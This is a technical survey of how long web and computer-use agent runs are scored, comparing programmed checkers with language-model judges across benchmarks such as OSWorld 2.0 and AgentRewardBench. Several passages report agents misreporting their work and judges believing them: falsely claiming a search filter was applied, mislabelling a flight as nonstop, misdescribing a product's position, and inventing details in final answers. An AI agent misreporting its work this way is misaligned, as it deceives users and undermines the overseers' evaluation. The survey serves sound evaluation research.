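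Other results leave no record that a checker can easily read. In the diagramming program Draw.io, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow connects the boxes as the user intended. Wei and colleagues left out of the benchmark 17 generated tasks that had at least one requirement code could not fully check.

Open-ended requests also have many valid outcomes. One of the hard tasks from Jang and colleagues is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with one real game at each. If each stadium had only ten suitable games, there would be 10^30 selections, before any choice of transport or accommodation. Nobody can list them all, so a checker must test properties of the plan, such as whether each stadium appears and each game is in the official schedule. Those checks are easy to program with a copy of the schedule, but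 the agent must also prioritise star players, which requires judgement to check, and find the cheaper way to travel between stops, which requires current prices.

### A request for ten knee surgeons

In a task like those in Odysseys, an agent might have to find ten verified knee surgeons, list each one's name, clinic and phone number in a spreadsheet, and leave their profile pages open.

| Requirement | Could a program check it? | Evidence and difficulties |
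|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet has ten complete rows | Yes | The saved file, or the online document if the checker has access to it |
| The rows describe ten different people | Mostly | The names, with a rule for variants such as "R. Lee" and "Robert Lee" |
| Ten profile pages are open | Mostly | The browser's list of tabs, although an address does not show whether the page loaded properly |
| Each open page belongs to a surgeon on the list | Mostly | The page's text, which should contain the name |
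| The phone numbers are correct | Partly | The profile pages, but every clinic has its own layout and may list several numbers |
| Each person operates on knees | Partly | The profile, which may mention only "joint replacement" or "sports medicine" |
| Each surgeon is verified | It depends on the meaning | A register of licences, if it allows automated searches; if the user wants the agent to compare sources, only the trajectory shows whether it did |

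The checker's author cannot store a single correct answer, because any ten suitable surgeons would do. A program could easily confirm the size and format of the result, but the surgeons' qualifications matter most to a patient and are among the hardest things to check. An agent that filled the spreadsheet with general orthopaedic doctors could pass the first four checks. The author could define "verified" as holding a current certificate from a named medical board. That would be easier to program, but narrower than what the user asked for.

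The open tabs make the task easier to score. Jang and colleagues had a language model rewrite their tasks to require visible results, such as open pages or items in a shopping cart, that a grader could observe in the browser. They also ran the agents on OSWorld's virtual machines, so a program could in principle read the tabs and saved files even though the websites are live. Their objection to handcrafted rules is therefore strongest for the content of the pages. A scorer could use a language model to judge the surgeons' qualifications and programmed checks for the rest of the task.

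### How OSWorld 2.0 scores long tasks

OSWorld 2.0 combines the two methods this way, but on websites its builders control. It hosts imitations of common services, such as MailHub in place of Gmail and ExpenseFlow for expense claims. Each site keeps its data in a structured record. The task's author fills in the record before the run, and the scoring program reads it afterwards, along with any files the agent uploaded. The program can therefore score an expense claim by reading the submitted fields and attachments directly.

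*OSWorld 2.0* has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, or about 2,900 in total. A program tests the final state against all of a task's checkpoints, in no fixed order. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints the agent satisfied, while the binary score counts only complete success. One agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

Errors in the checks affect the binary score much more than the partial score. With 27 conditions and the 2% error rate from the previous section's example, the binary score would reject 42% of perfect runs, while their average partial score would fall by only two points if the conditions have equal weight. Even with an error rate of 0.5% per condition, the binary score would reject about 13% of perfect runs. Detailed checks are therefore well suited to measuring progress on a long task, but a reliable binary verdict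 requires almost every check to be correct.

Language models decide 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half of the score on any task. They answer fixed yes-or-no questions about results that are hard to check with code, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements or whether an email suits its context. To test these judgements, people labelled three states from each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the main experiments, matched the human labels on 98.5% of the checkpoints. Three other models matched them on 93.0% to 94.9%. The models were generally more reliable on text than on images.

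Building the tasks took a lot of work. Twelve core contributors each annotated at least five tasks, and the person who proposed a task usually also prepared its documents, environment and scoring code. A coding agent then wrote unit tests, small programs that test parts of the checker. Two annotators independently completed each task, and several leading agents attempted it, partly to reveal solutions the task's author had not foreseen.

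The human completions give a rough lower bound on the labor involved. If the average task takes about as long as the median of 1.6 hours, completing all 108 tasks twice takes about 350 hours. That is more than the 300 hours WebChoreArena reports for all its annotation, and WebChoreArena has almost five times as many tasks. Running agents also costs money. In the main experiments, the best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or about $7,800 for one pass through the benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* describes expanding the benchmark as costly.

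The reviewers looked for false positives and false negatives. For example, a checker that examines only the waypoints could give an agent credit for a driving route when the task asks for the shortest walking route. The team used more flexible checks or a language model when valid results varied within known limits, and tightened the instruction or removed the task when the valid results were too open-ended. OSWorld 2.0 therefore shows that programmed checks are possible for many long tasks, but its tasks are not a random sample of what people might ask an agent to do. A programmed check for the knee surgeon request would probably need a directory of invented surgeons with known qualifications.

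The team also wrote eight checks for side effects and applied them to a subset of tasks. One detects whether an agent has exposed a fake password or access key that the team planted in the files. These checks measure safety separately from task completion.

Some scoring errors may remain. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour of four agents on all the tasks, and people verified the labels. Depending on the agent, 31% to 43% of runs were labelled as failures that plausibly involved a mismatch between the visible or intended state and what the environment or scorer recorded. These figures are not checker error rates, because the label also covers expired sessions, unavailable files and resets. But they are high enough to justify auditing the failure verdicts, as Dong and colleagues did in the previous section.

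### What happens when websites change

On the live web, a correct answer can become wrong even if the task stays the same. The WebWalker dataset of website questions depends on users to submit corrections as pages change, according to *WebChoreArena*. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, restricts some questions to content from a fixed period, such as January to May 2018. This keeps the answers stable but rules out questions about current information.

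Navi-Bench, which Yutori released in 2025, generates both the request and the success criteria as needed, using the current date and the current state of live sites, according to Jang and colleagues. A request for a hotel "next Friday", for example, would always refer to a future date. This avoids stored answers that go out of date, but maintainers still have to repair any code that reads a live site when a redesign breaks it.

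*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies website redesigns under controlled conditions, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each hosted in six designs based on different periods of the web. Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals, which gives 1,386 tasks across the six designs. The content stays the same across designs, so one reference answer works for every version. In the shop, each completed order produces a unique confirmation code, so a checker can look for an exact string.

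TIMEWARP's checkers are deterministic and rely very little on language models. They agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of runs by an agent that followed plans refined by people. However, the judge passed 757 of the 768 runs, so a checker that passed every run would have agreed with it 98.6% of the time. The result is good evidence that the checkers seldom reject runs that the judge accepts, but weak evidence that they catch faulty runs, because there were so few. The comparison was also with a model, not with people.

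Self-hosted benchmarks need repairs too, but their maintainers can decide when to make them. OSWorld 2.0 freezes the tasks, website code and system images in each release, and advises comparing scores only within the same release.

Copied sites allow this control, but they lack the blocks on automated visitors and the unexpected layout changes that agents meet on the live web. Benchmarks also tend to include fewer copied sites than live ones, partly because each copy takes work to build and may need a lot of storage (WebArena's copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB). OSWorld 2.0 has 31 hosted sites and TIMEWARP has three, whereas Online-Mind2Web uses 136 live ones. Ishmam and Marino found that agents relying on screenshots were especially sensitive to design changes, which suggests that a score on one fixed copy may not carry over to a redesigned site.

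### Checkers written by language models

Language models can now build the copied sites and write the checks. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a coding agent recreated 149 websites from screenshots, including their databases. A language model then wrote tasks and a validation program for each. In one task, a web agent must sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum monthly price of the first one. The validation program gets the correct answer by querying the copied database. Each site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and task generation. With about 50 tasks per site, that is roughly seven cents per task.

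Wang and colleagues generated 32,112 tasks with scoring code, using 94 imitation web applications and 16 desktop programs. One agent builds the starting state and a correct final state, while a second agent writes the scoring program without seeing the first agent's scripts. If one agent did both jobs, its program would tend to test whether a solver had repeated the construction steps instead of whether the task was complete. The two agents revise their work until the program distinguishes the starting state from the correct one. Language models then vote on the task's quality, and another agent attempts it. This attempt is important because a program that distinguishes those two states may still reject other valid results.

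Wei and colleagues reduce the work by writing inspection functions for each application instead of each task. Their 33 applications have an average of 17.7 functions each, or about 580 in total, which support roughly 6,900 checks. The researchers then run an agent on simple tasks and compare the checker's verdicts with a language model's. When the checker is wrong, a repair procedure revises its code or documentation. They found checker errors in 76 of 450 such runs and repaired 68.

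Two more papers test how well models write checkers in advance, without seeing a reference solution. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 models. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) mostly keeps the model fixed and changes the software that guides it. Neither paper includes browser tasks, and they share three authors, so they are not entirely independent.

| Source | Tasks | Compared with | Result |
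|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Copied websites | Four student reviewers, 30 cases | 76% of checkers correct |
| Wei and colleagues | Desktop applications | Human verdicts on 120 runs | 113 verdicts matched, against 95 for a language-model judge |
| Yin and colleagues | 222 tasks with tool calls, stored data or code | 4,993 labelled test cases | Accepted 21–70% of valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones, depending on the model |
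| Zhang and colleagues | Customer service, coding and command-line tasks | Verdicts of official checkers, after screening | Kappa of 0.47 to 0.79, depending on the benchmark |

Wei and colleagues got a strong result partly because of their methods. They tested the checkers on real applications and repaired them after real runs, which raised agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. They also excluded tasks that code could not fully check, which favours the checkers over the language-model judge.

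The 76% for copied websites comes from only 30 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 88%. The most common fault was that resetting a site filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Chae and colleagues report that rerunning the validation programs reliably finds and fixes such faults.

Yin and colleagues found that all 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. In the records they analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In one task, an agent had to submit a credit card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted actions that omitted a harmless lookup, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own test solution also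 omitted the lookup, and it ran out of test runs before confirming that any correct solution passed.

The models did worst on tasks with stored data, where they accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions on average. Those tasks resemble web tasks in some ways, but the checkers usually received a record of the agent's actions and often had to replay it. The checkers in the study by Ning and colleagues could read the data before and after a run, and they accepted about nine-tenths of the valid results. Direct access to the final data, which a self-hosted site provides, may explain part of the difference.

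The instructions given to the model also matter. On a customer-service benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used the same model with seven standard coding tools and measured kappas from 0.16 to 0.73. Their own system reached 0.79. It gives the model a list of the evidence that the checker will receive and tells it to give stored data priority over the agent's messages, because an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking without doing so. The checkers that the models did deliver still erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

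These results come mostly from short tasks. The three strongest agents in the study by Wei and colleagues averaged between 19 and 36 steps. The OSWorld 2.0 team tried having a language model propose long tasks, but the proposals had unrealistic documents, loosely connected steps and designs that overlooked valid solutions, so the team used them only as a source of ideas.

Yin and colleagues recommend testing whether a checker accepts one correct solution and then whether it accepts other permitted ones. Producing those solutions takes little time or money for a short task. For a task in OSWorld 2.0, a skilled person needs about 1.6 hours to produce one correct solution. An agent run may cost $72 and usually fails. Language models can make long checkers much cheaper to write, but people or agents still have to produce the correct solutions to test them.

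## How does an LLM judge read a whole trajectory, and how often do experts agree with it?

The full record of a long run may not fit in one request to a language model, or may make the few screens that matter hard to find. Designers therefore choose which parts of the trajectory the judge receives, which limits the mistakes it can detect.

### What four judges receive

The WebVoyager judge by He and colleagues receives the request, the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the agent's actions or reasoning. The judge in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, by Pan and colleagues (2024), receives all of the agent's thoughts and actions but only the last page, either as a screenshot or as a caption written by another model.

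In NNetNav, a method for collecting training runs, Murty and colleagues replaced the pages with text descriptions of what changed between them. One language model writes the descriptions by comparing the accessibility trees of successive pages. Another reads them and rates the run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success.

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It works in three steps:

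1. A language model reads the request and lists its key points, K = (k_1, ..., k_m), which are the requirements that a successful run must meet. For a restaurant search, they might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. A model describes each screenshot i_t and gives it a relevance score r(i_t) from 1 to 5. Screenshots that score at least a threshold δ become the key screenshots.
3. A model receives the task T, the key points, the full list of actions A and the key screenshots, and returns success or failure.

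The last step can be written as

O = Evaluator(T, K, A, {i_t : r(i_t) ≥ δ}).

WebJudge lists the requirements separately but returns one verdict, so it is still a whole-trajectory judge.

| Judge | Evidence it receives besides the request | Evidence it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | screenshots, final answer | actions, thoughts |
| Pan and colleagues | thoughts, actions, last page | all earlier pages |
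| NNetNav | written descriptions of page changes | the pages themselves |
| WebJudge | key points, actions, key screenshots | thoughts, final answer, other screenshots |

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Denver on 3 March. The agent ticks the nonstop filter at step 4, but changing the date at step 9 clears it. At step 12, the agent reports an $89 flight as nonstop, but the flight stops in Chicago.

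The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots showing the cleared filter, but it has to detect the change among a dozen images, and the answer it receives with them calls the flight nonstop. The judge by Pan and colleagues reads that the agent ticked the filter, and can catch the error only if the last page shows the stop or the unticked filter. The NNetNav judge's verdict depends on whether the describing model mentioned the filter at step 9. WebJudge would probably list "nonstop" as a key point, but it could still accept the run if it kept the screenshot from step 4 and discarded the later ones.

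Filtering and sorting errors made up 57.7% of the failures that Xue and colleagues found in OpenAI Operator's runs.

WebJudge omits the agent's final answer partly because some agents do not return one, and partly because final answers often contain invented details that mislead a judge. But when a user asks a question, the answer is what the user receives, and an agent can open the right page and then misreport its contents. A judge that sees only the pages and actions may accept such a run.

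WebJudge also needs many model calls. Judging a run with 100 screenshots takes about 102 calls: one for each screenshot, one for the key points and one for the verdict. To reduce the number of calls, Xue and colleagues trained a small model to select the screenshots. This version, WebJudge-7B, needs only two calls to a large model, however long the run is.

### The first agreement figures

The agreement rates that accompanied these designs come from different runs, and not all of them compare the judge with people.

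| Judge | First reported agreement | Compared with | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, with GPT-4V | 85.3% | people | a private subset of runs, at most 15 steps each |
| Pan and colleagues, best of four judges | 80.6% | WebArena's checkers | a GPT-4 agent on WebArena |
| NNetNav | no direct measurement | – | – |
| WebJudge, with OpenAI's o4-mini | 85.7% | people | six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web |

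The 80.6% for the judge by Pan and colleagues is hard to interpret because WebArena's checkers reject many successful runs. The comparison counts an error when the judge correctly accepts one of those runs, and agreement when it wrongly rejects one too. According to *AgentRewardBench*, researchers assessed the judges in NNetNav and similar methods by whether agents improved after training on the selected runs. Improvement shows that the judge was useful, but not how often it was right.

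Xue and colleagues compared several judge designs on the same runs, with the same underlying models. They also included the judge from AgentTrek, which receives screenshots and actions and requires the agent's stated reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with o4-mini | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | 66.9% | – | 3 |
| WebVoyager | 73.9% | 78.7% | 5 |
| Pan and colleagues | 79.4% | 79.5% | 6 |
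| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% | 6 |
| WebJudge-7B | – | 87.0% | 6 |

The number of agents varies because some did not supply the evidence that a judge requires. The three agents in the AgentTrek row succeeded on only 28% to 31% of the tasks. A judge that rejected every run would therefore have agreed with people about 70% of the time, which is more often than AgentTrek's judge did.

The WebVoyager judge agreed with people less often on this benchmark than the 85.3% originally reported. Xue and colleagues attribute this mainly to false claims in the agents' final answers, which led the judge to accept failed runs. They designed WebJudge for this benchmark, so the comparison may favour it. WebJudge-7B was also trained on data from three of the six agents, but on the other three it agreed with people on 84.3% to 87.3% of runs, slightly more than the o4-mini version of WebJudge.

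An agreement rate does not show whether a judge passes too many runs or too few. WebJudge gave all six agents a higher success rate than people did when it used GPT-4o, and a lower one when it used o4-mini. The prompts and the runs were the same, so the direction of the bias depended on the judge's model.

### Twelve judges on 1,302 runs

*AgentRewardBench*, published in April 2025, tested judges on a wider range of runs. Agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL attempted 351 tasks from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. Each WorkArena++ task combines several pieces of office work in ServiceNow. The Llama 3.3 agent did not attempt the VisualWebArena tasks because the model cannot read images. The agents produced 1,302 runs, and 1,106 of these formed the test set.

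Six web agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from each run. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

The 12 judges were two versions of the design by Pan and colleagues, the NNetNav judge, and nine versions of a new, simplified judge. The simplified judge receives the address, action and reasoning for every step, plus the last page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. It answers all the questions in one response. The older designs ran on newer models than they originally used, which should have helped them.

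| Scorer | Last page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | – | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Pan and colleagues | caption | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Pan and colleagues | screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav | – | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o | page text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simplified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | page text | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Simplified, Llama 3.3 | page text | 67.7% | 79.0% |
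| Simplified, Qwen2.5-VL | page text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o mini | page text | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Simplified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o | screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Simplified, Qwen2.5-VL | screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o mini | screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. For NNetNav, the share was almost half. The benchmarks' official rule-based checkers were more precise but accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the rule accepts only the park's name.

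No judge was the most precise on every benchmark. The judges' precision ranged from 77% to 100% on the basic WorkArena tasks, and from 43% to 67% on WorkArena++, which uses the same platform for longer tasks. Part of this drop is because agents succeeded much less often on WorkArena++, and precision falls when successes are rare. But the GPT-4o judge's recall, which does not depend on the success rate in that way, also fell, from 94.6% to 55.8%.

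The published rates imply the following counts for the 1,106 test runs, of which experts considered 295 successful.

| | GPT-4o judge with page text | Official rules |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted, out of 295 | 245 | 165 |
| Failures accepted, out of 811 | 106 | 32 |
| False positive rate | 13.1% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with experts | 85.9% | 85.4% |

The judge and the rules agreed with the experts almost equally often, but the judge's errors were mostly false positives, while the rules' were mostly false negatives. The judge's 85.9% agreement rate is close to the rates first reported for the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge. A judge can agree with people on about 85% of runs and still be wrong about nearly a third of the runs it accepts. For comparison, two annotators agreed with each other on 89.3% of the runs in one batch.

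The agents' low success rate also lowered precision. If an agent succeeded on 60% of its tasks, instead of the 27% here, the GPT-4o judge's precision would be about 90%, assuming its error rates stayed the same. They might not, since a stronger agent's failures may be harder to recognise.

The data also include runs that WebArena's rules passed, which audits of failed runs leave out. The rates imply that the rules passed 81 WebArena runs, 17 of which experts considered failures. Of the 229 runs that the rules rejected, experts considered 55 (24%) successful. Dong and colleagues found a rate of 21.7% in a much smaller sample from the same collection. The dataset has up to eight WebArena tasks from each combination of website and type of check, so rare types of check count for more than they would in a full WebArena score.

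### Opposite biases and a reversed ranking

These errors changed the agents' measured success rates. Each cell in the table below gives the rate according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge with page text, and the official rules, in that order.

| Agent | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ | All five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 / 64.1 / 30.8 | 28.3 / 34.8 / 23.9 | 18.4 / 20.7 / 8.1 | 33.0 / 38.0 / 20.4 |
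| GPT-4o | 42.3 / 50.0 / 25.6 | 35.9 / 47.8 / 17.4 | 18.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 | 31.3 / 35.3 / 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 / 52.6 / 29.5 | 21.7 / 34.8 / 17.4 | 13.8 / 14.9 / 11.5 | 22.3 / 31.7 / 19.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 / 27.6 / 18.4 | – | 9.2 / 5.8 / 3.5 | 17.0 / 17.5 / 13.3 |

The rules gave a lower success rate than the experts in every cell, while the judge gave a higher one in all but two cells, both on WorkArena++.

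The rules underestimated some agents more than others, so their rankings differed from the experts'. Experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL on all three benchmarks in the table. The rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead on WebArena and WorkArena++ and tied the two on VisualWebArena. They also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, where experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

The reversal on WebArena involves few runs. Each agent attempted 78 tasks. The rules passed 20 runs by GPT-4o and 23 by Qwen2.5-VL, while experts counted 33 and 26 successes. The rules' total was therefore 13 too low for GPT-4o and 3 too low for Qwen2.5-VL, and that 10-run difference is larger than Qwen2.5-VL's three-run lead under the rules. The undercounts may differ because the rules are sensitive to wording and the agents word their answers differently, but *AgentRewardBench* does not establish the cause.

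The judge did not reliably rank the models in the same order as the experts. It also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena and WorkArena++, although it ranked them correctly on all five benchmarks combined. On WebArena, it overcounted Qwen2.5-VL's successful runs by 15 and GPT-4o's by 6. Since the judge was GPT-4o, it showed no sign of favouring its own model's runs there.

### Page text and screenshots

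The researchers also changed what the GPT-4o mini judge received, while keeping the list of actions and reasoning.

| Last page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Page text only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Adding page text to the screenshot lowered precision by 2.4 points, which *AgentRewardBench* interprets as a sign that the extra information distracted the judge. But recall rose by 3.4 points, and F1 barely changed. The judge accepted about 30 more runs, of which about 10 were successes and 20 were failures. A modest difference in one small model is weak evidence that page text harms judges in general.

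More surprisingly, in the last row of the table, a judge that saw only the agent's reported steps but no page had a precision less than four points below that of a judge with a screenshot. The judge evidently based much of its verdict on the agent's own account.

A larger experiment in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It gave judges the last five screenshots of a run and the text of every thought and action. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while removing only the thoughts lowered it by 1.8 points. The actions are therefore valuable evidence, and the agent's reasoning adds less to accuracy than its length might suggest.

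### Four kinds of error

*AgentRewardBench* examines errors by the GPT-4o judge to find out why judges accept failed runs. It describes four common kinds of error but does not report how often each occurred.

A *grounding mismatch* occurs when the agent misunderstands the screen and the judge relies on the agent's description. In one task, a user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second item in the first row, an energy drink, but wrote that this was the item in the requested position. The judge had no screenshot and accepted the run. A screenshot of the product grid would have exposed the mistake, but a screenshot of only the last page might show just the product the agent opened.

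An agent's *misleading reasoning* can affect a judge even when the agent's other steps contradict it. In a WorkArena++ task, the agent had to apply a search filter containing a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it said it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation and marked the run as successful.

The judge can also *miss a detail of the instruction*. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, Cocoa Puffs, and put it in the cart, but never placed the order. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. WebJudge's list of key points addresses this kind of error if the list includes the purchase and the judge checks for it in the final verdict.

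In other cases the judge *misreads an action*. One task asked for the minimum driving time from the Animal Rescue League of Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The Qwen2.5-VL agent brought up the travel time on the screen but then used the action that reports a task as impossible, so the user would have received no answer. The judge had the screenshot and correctly noted that the time was visible, but it overlooked what the last action meant.

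In the product-grid and search-filter cases, the judge believed a false statement by the agent. Withholding the agent's thoughts, as WebJudge does, removes that source of error. It would not help in the cereal and driving-time cases, where the actions showed that the agent had not finished the task.

The judges were much worse at identifying side effects. Experts flagged side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs. The GPT-4o judge with page text caught 66 of them, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct, so it flagged roughly 860 runs. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks about unnecessary actions that *could* lead to side effects, which describes almost any stray click. The same judge detected repeated actions well, with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall.

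### What has changed with newer judges

The judges in *AgentRewardBench* use models from 2024 and early 2025. Later tests on its runs show higher precision, but often lower recall.

Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge on the collection. Using the same version of GPT-4o as the simplified judge, WebJudge reached 73.7% precision, compared with the simplified judge's 69.8%, so the improvement comes from the design alone. With o4-mini, precision rose to 82.0%, close to the official rules' 83.8%. But like the rules, the o4-mini version rejected many successful runs. Its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules and 5.9 for WebJudge with GPT-4o. On WebArena, for example, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.3%, while experts gave it 55.1%.

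In a November 2026 test, Subramanian found the same pattern in newer models (*To Jev or Not to Jev*). The test used 292 of the runs, drawn from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena, and 92 of the 292 had succeeded. Each judge returned a probability of success, and 50% or higher counted as acceptance. The false positive and agreement rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Agreement |
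|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 8.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 7.0% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 3.0% | 83.6% |

All four judges were more precise than any judge in the original study. Opus 5.5 accepted only 6 of the 200 failed runs but rejected 42 of the 92 successful ones. None of the four agreed with the experts more often than the GPT-4o judge had in 2025.

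The tests differ, so this does not show that judges have stopped improving. Subramanian used about a quarter of the runs and gave the judges no screenshots, even for VisualWebArena, where many tasks depend on images. Subramanian also cut the agent's reasoning at each step to 400 characters and the text of the last page to 12,000. A careful judge may reject a successful run if the evidence of success is missing.

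The results also depend on the 50% cut-off. Opus 5.5 gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, a measure that does not depend on the cut-off. The model therefore ranked the runs well, and a lower cut-off would have recovered some of the missed successes but produced more false positives.

A single pair of precision and recall figures can make a weaker judge look better. Kev-4B is a small model that returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning. At the 50% cut-off, it accepted 88.0% of the successes with 65.3% precision, much like the judges of 2025, and had a higher F1 than Opus 5.5. But when Subramanian raised its cut-off to match the precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell to 29.3%, less than half that of GPT-5.6.

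Side effects remained difficult to detect. The four large models had F1 scores of 27% to 34%, better than the best judge's 21% in the original study. The comparison is rough because only 19 runs in the newer test had side effects.

Newer judges are not strict in every test. Sun and colleagues evaluated 27 models on 1,019 new runs from websites, phones and desktop computers. Because GPT-4o was among them, older and newer models can be compared directly on the same runs.

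| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 89.7% |

The newer models rejected a few more successful runs but accepted far fewer failed ones, so their accuracy was clearly higher. Wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one across all 27 judges, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task.

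The difference between the two studies may come partly from the evidence, since these judges received screenshots and the full text of the agent's steps. It may also come from the human labels, because Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail a run if the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the environment, even when the answer was correct. The judges' prompt included the same rule, but a judge that applied it less strictly than the annotators would appear lenient.

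Results also depend heavily on which runs the researchers choose. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 especially difficult runs, many of which the annotators had disagreed on. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges that use tools to search through long computer-use runs, and the best three reached a balanced accuracy of 76.0% to 80.9%. The old GPT-4o judge's balanced accuracy on the *AgentRewardBench* runs works out at 85%, although GPT-4o is a much weaker model.

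The same LLM judge can be too strict about one deviation and too lenient about another. In one error that *AgentHorizon* describes, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a successful run because the agent had saved a copy of a code repository in the program's default folder instead of the folder named in the task. In another, it accepted a run that had a harmful side effect, while GPT-5.5 rejected the same run.

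Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used Gemini 3 Pro as a judge to select training runs for a smaller agent. Like the judge in *AgentRewardBench*, which both had worked on, it answers a fixed set of questions about each run. It also receives a hint, written along with the task, that describes the expected result, such as a new file with a particular name in a repository. These hints could help the judge catch details it would otherwise miss and interpret unclear final pages. The judge accepted 2,322 of about 3,000 runs, but Lù and Reddy did not measure its false positive rate against human labels.

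## What makes judging harder as the trajectory gets longer?

A longer trajectory can lead to more wrong verdicts. The decisive evidence may appear on only a few of many screens, or only for a moment, and the judge must either leave some screens out or search through all of them. Long tasks also usually have more requirements, and the judge can overlook any of them. Finally, agents complete long tasks less often, which lowers a judge's precision even if it reads long runs as well as short ones.

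### Scattered and brief evidence

*AgentHorizon*, the benchmark of long computer-use runs from the previous section, includes a 115-step recording of work on a logo in the graphics programs Inkscape and GIMP. The instruction asks for a triangle, but the recording shows a pentagon. The later steps recolour the shape and export the design as requested, so the run looks complete. To reject it, a judge has to notice that the shape on the canvas doesn't match one word of the instruction.

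The pentagon remains visible in the final design, so the judge has several chances to notice it. Other evidence is visible only briefly, such as a confirmation message that disappears at the next click. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write a run of T steps as

τ = (s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, ..., a_T, s_T)

where a_t is the action at step t and s_t is the screenshot after it. The decisive change can occur at any step. A judge that reads only s_T, or a fixed selection of screenshots, can therefore only approximate the verdict of someone who has seen the whole run.

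Evidence of success can also lie in the middle of a trajectory. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 phone-agent runs with human labels. With GPT-5-mini as the judge's model, 48 runs were misjudged by at least four of five established judge designs. The most common cause, in 12 of these runs, was that the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. In another seven, the agent had made a change that the screenshots did not clearly show.

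Only 1.3% of those 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so judges make this mistake even when runs are short. A longer run gives an agent more chances to keep going after it has finished, but the phone runs do not show how much that matters.

### Dropping screenshots or searching through them

By default, the WebVoyager judge that Rosset and colleagues tested keeps at most the last 30 screenshots. That covers all of a 15-step run, but only about a quarter of the 115-step logo recording, roughly steps 86 to 115. The judge would get the finished design at step 105, but not the canvas at step 38 or the choice of colour at step 77.

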